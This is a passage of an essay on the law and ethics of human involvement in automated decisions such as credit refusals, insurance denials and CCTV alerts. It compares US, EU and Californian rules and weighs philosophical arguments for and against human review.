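American credit law focuses on giving applicants reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It cannot just tell her that she failed to reach the required score. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to know which agency supplied it and to dispute inaccurate information.

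These duties apply whether an underwriter or a computer refused the loan, so a lender cannot avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Neither law requires a person to take part in the decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an applicant has a right to the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet* only if the decision was automated, and has to ask for it.

Health insurers face stricter rules in some states. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may make that judgement, after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and provider's recommendation. The law also bars software from basing its determinations solely on group data, which would be relevant to a program like nH Predict.

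The requirement to consider the patient's history matters more than the requirement for a doctor's signature. ProPublica reported that Cigna doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the files, which would meet only the signature requirement. Arizona has adopted a similar rule that requires a medical director to use independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

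State laws do not apply to every patient. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves. It also governs Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public health insurance for older Americans, which covered the patients in the nH Predict dispute. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage plans to have a suitably qualified clinician review any refusal based on medical necessity and to consider the patient's own circumstances.

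California has also defined human involvement for a wider range of automated decisions, in privacy regulations that businesses must comply with from January 2027. The person involved must know how to interpret the system's output, must analyse it with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the decision counts as made without human involvement. The regulations do not cover many lenders' data because a federal financial privacy law already does.

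### A reviewer who approves everything

Suppose an employee reviews 200 recommended refusals a day and upholds every one. She may never open the files, or she may read each file and find the recommendation correct. Her override rate is zero in both cases, but the legal result can differ.

| Rule | She never opens the files | She reads them and always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Her lender's decisions are probably solely automated | They are probably not, but an outside agency's score may still be a decision |
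| British rules since 2026 | Her involvement is probably not meaningful, so the safeguards apply | Her involvement is probably meaningful |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Depends on the system's design and on her competence, training and authority | The same |
| California's SB 1120, if she is a clinician reviewing medical necessity | The insurer breaks the law | The insurer can comply |
| US credit notices | The lender must give reasons | The lender must give reasons |

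A rule that requires a person in each decision is easy to understand, but its simplest form is easy to evade. Under Baum and Laux's definition, even an employee who never opens a file is in the loop. Regulators have responded by defining what the person must do. California does this most concretely by listing what the clinician must consider.

A requirement for effective oversight lets a lender use a well-trained supervisor instead of having someone approve every case. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but it does not set a share of mistakes they must catch. A lender may therefore appear to comply if its employee has taken a course, has the right display and is allowed to override the software, even if she approves every case without reading it.

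Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies, and after the Uber case it would be unwise to rely on an organisation chart to do so. It could instead plant wrong outputs among its cases and count how many its reviewers correct, although none of these rules requires this. A lender that could show that its employee caught 45 of 50 planted errors would have much better evidence of meaningful involvement than a log of her clicks. If she caught none, the lender would know that it had to treat its decisions as automated.

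### Questions the courts have not settled

The CJEU has not decided how much human review a decision needs to fall outside Article 22. It did not have to in SCHUFA, because software alone produced the score. National courts can use the guidelines' distinction between real and token involvement, but no CJEU judgment establishes whether spending 30 seconds on a file is enough, or whether a reviewer may rely on a summary that the same software wrote.

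It is also unclear when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. Refusing almost every applicant with a low score is enough, but the Court did not say whether it would be enough to refuse 60 per cent of them, or to use the score only to decide which applications go to an underwriter. In the second case, the applicant might wait three days longer but still get her loan, so the effect on her might not be significant.

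The SCHUFA judgment may not apply in the same way to a lender that calculates its own scores. The Court was partly concerned that the agency would have no duty to explain and the bank would lack the information to do so. That gap does not arise when one company holds the information and makes the decision. But if courts limited the judgment to outside agencies, two applicants scored by identical software could have different rights, depending on who ran it.

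The same uncertainty affects cameras. If a shopping centre's software flags visitors as suspected thieves and the guards remove almost everyone it flags, the flag could itself be a decision by analogy with SCHUFA, even though a guard chooses to act on it. The CJEU has ruled on credit scores but not on alerts. A visitor whom the guards remove could bring such a case, but she would first have to find out that software had flagged her.

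Courts have not yet applied the AI Act's oversight duties for credit and insurance, which begin in December 2027. They will have to decide whether "effective" oversight depends only on the reviewer's training and powers or also on her results. A lender that knows its trained reviewer misses most errors planted to test her could be in breach of Article 14 if results count, but could comply if they don't.

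## What justification a decision-maker owes

A lender can obey the law and still have no good reason for its level of automation. American credit law, for example, requires it to give reasons for refusing credit but lets it choose whether an employee or a computer decides. The lender's obligations beyond the law depend on what it has to justify and to whom.

### The system, its level and the single case

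When a lender's software refuses an applicant, the justification the lender owes her depends on her complaint. If she says that lenders should not use credit scores at all, the lender has to justify using the system. If she accepts scores but objects that no employee read her application, it has to justify the level of automation it chose. If she accepts automatic refusals in general but says that hers was a mistake, it has to justify its decision in her case.

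Justifying a policy does not justify every decision made under it. A low error rate may support a lender's policy of automatic refusals, but it does not show that the lender was right to refuse a woman because of somebody else's default in her file. If an employee then corrects the file, that resolves her case but does not show that the policy is sound.

CCTV needs a similar division. Cameras in a shopping centre film everybody, and most of those people have done nothing wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, the usual defence is the consequentialist one that the benefits to the public outweigh the intrusion. Justification for singling somebody out, for example by tapping her phone, depends more on reasons specific to her, such as evidence that she has committed a crime. A station may therefore have good reason to install cameras but not to follow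 a particular passenger.

| What needs justifying | Whom the organisation mainly has to answer to | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Using the system at all | The public | Its purpose, its harms and what else could serve the purpose |
| The level of automation | A supervisor, such as a regulator, an auditor or the organisation's board | The errors of each possible arrangement, and whether review corrects them |
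| The decision in one case | The person affected | The reasons, in a form that she can check and answer |

A decision-maker owes the public a justification because many people cannot avoid the system, and because some of its effects show up only across many cases. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp argue in *Ethics and algorithmic processes for decision making and decision support* that individual rights only partly address these collective effects. A loan applicant can check her own refusal but cannot see whether the lender refuses unusually many people from her district. A supervisor can investigate that, and can also examine evidence that the organisation has good reason not to publish, such as which movements trigger a camera alert.

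The people who run the organisation must provide all of these justifications. Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp point out that programs carry out tasks but do not act, so ethical demands apply to the people who design and use them. Responsibility may be spread among researchers, data scientists and the organisation that uses the result. A lender that uses a supplier's model to refuse people has chosen to do so, even if it can blame the supplier for the model's faults.

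### Attention to the individual case

One argument for human involvement is that only a person can do justice to an individual case, as Binns argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Justice sometimes requires a decision-maker to assess a case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. An algorithmic system can only generalise from earlier cases or apply a general rule.
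3. A person can use her judgement to assess the case itself.
4. Where this kind of justice matters, a person therefore has to take part.

If an applicant missed three loan payments because she was in a coma, an employee can see that this is not evidence of carelessness, even if the employee has never seen such a case.

But people generalise too. The employee relies on what she knows about comas and about people who pay their bills when they are well. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, has argued that even good judgement often depends on sound generalisations. On one philosophical account, treating somebody as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. By that standard, a model that analyses two years of an applicant's bank statements treats her more individually than an employee who judges her by her postcode.

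This objection defeats the third premise as stated, but not a weaker version of it. A person can recognise that a fact matters even if nobody listed it in advance, and she can ask for more facts. The Chinese loan officers who interviewed applicants added value by doing this. But a language model can now also read a letter about a stay in hospital, so it is no longer clear that only people have this ability. Testing is needed to establish how well a model weighs such a letter.

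Binns identifies two difficulties with individual justice. It can conflict with consistency, since two applicants with the same history may get different answers from different employees. It can also be unequal if only some people benefit from human judgement. A referral band creates this inequality by design, because employees review applicants with middling scores but not those with very low ones. A lender that uses one has to explain why the lowest-scoring applicants don't need that review.

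The argument is also stronger for some decisions than for others. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue. A friend who walks past sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red.

Huq sees no obvious objection to using purely statistical evidence for predictions, such as those made in bail decisions. Evidence like the friend's matters more when holding somebody responsible for what she did. If the authorities punish people on evidence that would have been the same had they been innocent, the punishment gives nobody a reason to behave well. A lender that refuses a loan is making a prediction, but a guard who stops a passenger as a pickpocket is acting on a claim about what she has done.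 Her age and clothes would be the same if she were innocent, whereas footage of her hand in a stranger's bag would not exist. Software can detect the hand as well as an operator can, so the argument concerns the kind of evidence and only indirectly who examines it.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq doubts that people have a general right to a human decision. He writes about American public bodies that grant benefits or use coercion, not private lenders. He considers four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and automation's wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these supports it.

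The hardest case for him is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she was refused federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into the result. It seems obvious that she should have had a right to that official's help. Huq's reply has four steps:

1. A right to human review has to answer for all the errors that it leads to, including those in other people's cases.
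2. Reviewers change correct decisions as well as wrong ones, and people with bad claims appeal alongside people with good ones.
3. The evidence suggests that human overrides generally increase the number of errors.
4. If a system makes mistakes, improving it helps everyone, while reviewing single cases can delay the improvement.

For the third step, he cites what happened after the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences rose sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities rose too. In two studies of probation officers, overriding a risk score made predictions less accurate. In a later essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq illustrates the second step with a hypothetical in which mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low but correct grades. If some of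 them succeed, the grades become less accurate overall.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The machine's stated confidence should match its accuracy, but it should also avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not use a machine where nothing measurable corresponds to what the decision is about, or where the decision requires moral judgement. He also allows that needing a person slows an organisation down, which may be a good reason to keep one where the power is dangerous, as with armed drones.

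The third step is the weakest because its evidence comes from only two fields, sentencing and probation. Suppliers who gave trade credit made better decisions when they had more discretion, particularly about customers on whom the model had little information. Whether overrides help depends on what the reviewer knows, and an organisation can measure their effect.

Huq's answer to Taylor herself is also incomplete. He says an error is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts still hear an appeal from a prisoner who says he is one of them. Once Taylor has pointed out that the record belongs to somebody else, an agency that leaves the refusal in place is making a mistake it could avoid.

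Huq rightly worries that an official cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones, but this is less of a problem when the appeal concerns a plain fact. A birth certificate can show whether the criminal record the agency found is Taylor's, so the official need not judge Taylor's character. People can therefore have a claim both to a good system and to have factual mistakes corrected.

### Judges who could be judged

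If machines become more accurate than people, arguments from accuracy will no longer support human decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, therefore look for an argument that would survive this. Their main example is the criminal jury:

1. In a democracy, the people who make decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision themselves.
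2. A juror could one day be a defendant, and a machine could not.
3. Replacing jurors with machines would therefore damage democratic equality, even if the verdicts became more accurate.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the term "role-reversibility" for the ideal that a person who judges others could also be judged. In their view, a juror who knows that she could have been in the defendant's place judges him as an equal, which makes the verdict an act of self-government. They add that the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

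Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. For instance, if its purpose is to make judges take care, human judges may need to be vulnerable to the law, but a machine could be careful for other reasons. This reply works only if role-reversibility has no value beyond the ends it serves, so it will not persuade someone who thinks that being judged by an equal matters in itself.

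*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), a later defence, argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. This still allows the rest of the decision to be automated. A machine could establish that a tenant owes three months' rent and leave an official to decide whether to evict him. Mercy can also be unfair, because officials may show more of it to people like themselves.

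The argument is strongest where the state punishes people in the public's name, and much weaker for a private lender, which does not claim to govern anybody. CCTV operators fall in between. An operator also uses stations, where other operators can watch her. But a 45-year-old operator will never again be a teenager with her hood up, and the operators Norris and Armstrong observed evidently did not feel enough sympathy with teenagers to leave them alone. The ideal also requires the operator herself to do the judging, so the fact that she could one day be on the screen makes little difference if she has three seconds for each clip.

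### Explanations that people can use

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations from institutions that have power over them and that most people cannot avoid. She bases this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to such an institution and pursue them within it. People need to know the institution's rules to plan ahead, and if they want to contest a mistake, they also need to know how it applied those rules to them and what is supposed to justify the rules. Opaque decisions threaten this interest. Explanations protect it, and she thinks institutions can bear the burden of providing them.

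An applicant who knows that a lender counts unused credit cards against her can cancel them before she applies. If the lender refuses her because of a debt she has already paid, she can send it the receipt.

This argument does not require a person to make the decision. A fully automated lender with clear rules could satisfy it, unlike a loan officer who refuses people on a hunch. The argument counts against a model that nobody can explain, whether the model decides alone or advises an employee. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, cites a related warning that organisations should not be able to escape responsibility by building systems too complex to explain.

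The drawbacks may be greater than Vredenburgh allows. If a station published the movements that trigger an alert, pickpockets would avoid them. Tsamados and colleagues note that people with better digital skills are also better at exploiting such information, so openness can create a new inequality. They add that too much detail can leave people understanding less. They treat transparency as a means to other ends, which suggests a way to limit these drawbacks. A station can keep its triggers secret and still tell a passenger, after a guard has stopped her, what the camera recorded and how to complain. She can then contest the stop, though she could not have known beforehand how to avoid it.

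### Reviewers who take the blame

Adding a reviewer can change who is blamed for a mistake without making the mistake less likely. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

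One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation and received much of the blame, although the designers had given them a misleading display.

A CCTV operator who has to confirm an alert every three seconds has almost no influence on the resulting decisions, but she can still be blamed for them. If guards search an innocent man in front of a crowd, the log will show that she confirmed the alert, and the station can call the search her error.

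A person's involvement in an automated decision helps justify it only through what she does, such as correcting errors, listening to the person affected, or exercising enough real control to be fairly held responsible. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and whether anybody has evidence of it. They also describe an incentive to skip these questions. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention a person without specifying her role. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* also rejects the idea that putting a person between the software and the outcome makes a system accountable.

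Someone can be responsible for a decision even if no person makes it, because people choose the software, set its threshold and decide how many seconds the operator gets. A manager with the power to change those things can answer for the search better than the operator can. Holding the operator responsible instead makes it less likely that anyone will change them. The organisation therefore owes a justification to its reviewers as well as to the people they judge. It has to show the reviewers that they have enough time, information and authority for the responsibility it gives them.

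### When keeping people in charge needs a defence

Debates about automation usually put the burden of proof on those who want to automate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* discusses Huq's article and draws from it the idea that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. If so, those who want humans to decide should bear the same burden of proof.

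Suppose a lender's underwriters wrongly refuse 300 applicants a month, and software would wrongly refuse 200. A wrong refusal does the same damage whether a person or software makes it. A lender that replaced the software with underwriters would have to justify the extra 100 refusals. A lender that has always used underwriters causes the same extra 100 by not switching, and its past practice alone is a poor justification.

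A public body can face the same question. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to relying on people, who found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Public trust may have been a good reason for the change, but the city also owed an explanation to residents whose dangerous pipes stayed in the ground longer.

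Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that bad human decision-making does not by itself justify automation. They argue that software relies too much on what can be counted, which can change the nature of the decision. A housing official might ask whether a tenant deserves another chance, while the software estimates how likely he is to miss a payment. In that case, the two error rates measure performance on different tasks, so a lower rate for the software does not show that it is better. Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often review algorithmic output badly, so adding a human reviewer may not restore what the software left out.

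This objection is a reason to check what is being decided under each arrangement before comparing errors, but the organisation still has to make the comparison. If the official and the software both only estimate the risk of a missed payment, the objection does not apply.

Others may defend human decisions for reasons besides accuracy, such as role-reversibility. Those reasons count, but acting on them means more errors, which harm the people whom the organisation wrongly refuses or stops. Someone who wants manual operation for the sake of dignity should be willing to say how many extra errors they would accept. Dignity can also be a reason to automate, as Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who often face contempt, might find it less humiliating to deal with software.

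An organisation should justify its choice whether it keeps people in a decision or removes them, but it may reasonably ask for stronger evidence before removing them. Software repeats the same mistake in every office, and a lender that has dismissed its underwriters cannot quickly get their skills back. The amount of evidence can depend on how much harm a wrong choice would do and how easily the organisation could reverse it.

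### What an adequate justification contains

The following list combines the moral arguments with the evidence on errors and review. None of the writers discussed here proposes the whole list, though Ben Green comes closest. He wants public agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before they begin.

- Purpose. The organisation states what the system should detect or predict, and why that is worth the harm it does. Macnish's premise that ineffective surveillance is unjustified belongs here.
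- Feasible alternatives. It compares the chosen level with other levels, including manual operation, and with having no system.
- Measured errors and who bears them. It counts both kinds of error for each serious alternative, on its own cases, and separately for different groups of people. If it adds them up as an expected cost, it defends the weights.
- Evidence that review works. It shows how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct and how many correct ones they spoil. If it has no such evidence, it does not present their approval as a safeguard.
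- A route of appeal. It tells people about decisions that harm them, gives them reasons they can use, and lets somebody with authority correct the result. It also checks a sample of cases in which nobody appealed.
- Conditions for changing the level. It says in advance which results would lead it to automate more or less, and who will decide.

If the organisation has no stated purpose, its justification fails, because nobody can say what counts as an error. Measurements are often missing at the start, and the organisation can collect them in a limited trial that is easy to stop. The list also requires the organisation to state how many false stops it would accept to catch one pickpocket. It does not set that number, but others can dispute the number once it is stated.

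### Camera alerts in a station

In the earlier station example, the purpose is to catch pickpockets, which is specific enough to test. The station can have guards stop everybody the software flags, or have an operator check each clip first. A careful operator would spare 899 innocent people a day from being stopped, but would also let nine more pickpockets go.

Full automation would harm innocent people, and unlike loan applicants, they did not ask to be judged. The guard also acts on a claim about what a person has done, so the station should have evidence of the act itself, which an operator can look for by watching the clip. The station therefore has a good case for partial automation, in which a human decides whether a guard should approach someone.

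That case depends on the operator being careful. If she upholds 90 per cent of planted false alerts, she is like the careless operator in the earlier example, and the station cannot use her review to justify its system. It should give her more time or better clips, or suspend the alerts until its reviewers improve.

The station also has to decide whether she should see every camera. In the example, the wider view helped catch three more pickpockets but led to 50 more false stops. It would also let her follow people for private reasons. Given those figures, the station could reasonably show her only the flagged clips. Current video models often miss unusual behaviour, and if the software missed most pickpockets, the wider view would be easier to defend.

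To allow appeals, guards could give everyone they stop a card with the time, a short reason and a way to complain. The station would keep the clip until the time for complaining had passed. It could also agree to reconsider the level of automation if the software's false alerts fell from 999 to 50 a day. The careful operator would then spare 45 innocent people while letting nine pickpockets go, or five people spared for each pickpocket, compared with about 100 now. Evidence of the act would still be necessary, but the argument from errors would be far weaker.

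The station might be justified in fully automating a different alert in the same control room. Suppose software detects a passenger who has collapsed on the platform and calls a first-aider. A false alarm means a short walk for the first-aider, without anyone being accused, while the passenger could die if the call is delayed until an operator approves it. If tests showed that false alarms were rare enough for first-aiders to keep responding, the station would have no good reason to require that approval. An operator could still watch for collapses that the software missed.

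### A lender's automatic refusals

Suppose a lender's software refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applicants. The lender's purpose is to lend to people who can repay without hardship, so it should measure affordability as well as defaults. It could have underwriters make every decision, have them review every refusal, or let the software refuse the clear cases and have employees hear appeals.

The lender's automatic refusal is easier to justify than an automatic stop in the station because the lender is making a prediction, for which statistical evidence is less objectionable. The lender can also give applicants its reasons and usually correct a mistake, although an applicant may still lose a car or a flat because of the delay.

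To find out whether earlier review would help, the lender can send a random sample of its refusals to underwriters and follow the loans they approve. On the profit and loss figures used earlier, the lender would break even on those loans, before paying the underwriters, if 10 per cent of the borrowers defaulted. If the underwriters see only the file the software saw and their choices do no better than break even, reviewing all 4,000 refusals would cost £40,000 and help few people who could afford the loan. The lender could then justify full automation for clear refusals if it also met the rest of the list. In the EU, it would also need one of the exceptions to the ban on solely automated decisions.

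A lender should treat applications with missing or contradictory data differently, because an underwriter can phone the applicant and get information the model lacks. Daly's *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice* describes a Canadian visa system that shows one way to separate them. Software approves the eligibility of straightforward applicants and sends those of medium or high complexity to officers. It labels files by complexity, not by likelihood of success, so the officer has no obvious prediction to confirm. A lender could likewise send incomplete applications to an underwriter without a score. But the Canadian software refuses nobody, so the example supports only these referrals, not automatic refusals.

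Appeals would not be enough to find the lender's mistakes, because few people appeal. Suppose staff recheck 200 unchallenged refusals and find that six were based on wrong data. That is 3 per cent, which would mean about 120 of the 4,000, though with so small a sample the true number could plausibly range from about 45 to 255. The lender should correct the six, look for the cause, and search for other refusals with the same problem. It could commit in advance to reviewing every refusal before it takes effect if the error rate stayed above a stated limit.

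The answer would change again if a public housing office used similar software to refuse assistance. An applicant like Catherine Taylor may have nowhere else to apply, and a week's delay could leave her homeless. The office would have much more reason than the lender to have someone check her identity and hear from her before refusing, even if its software made no more mistakes.
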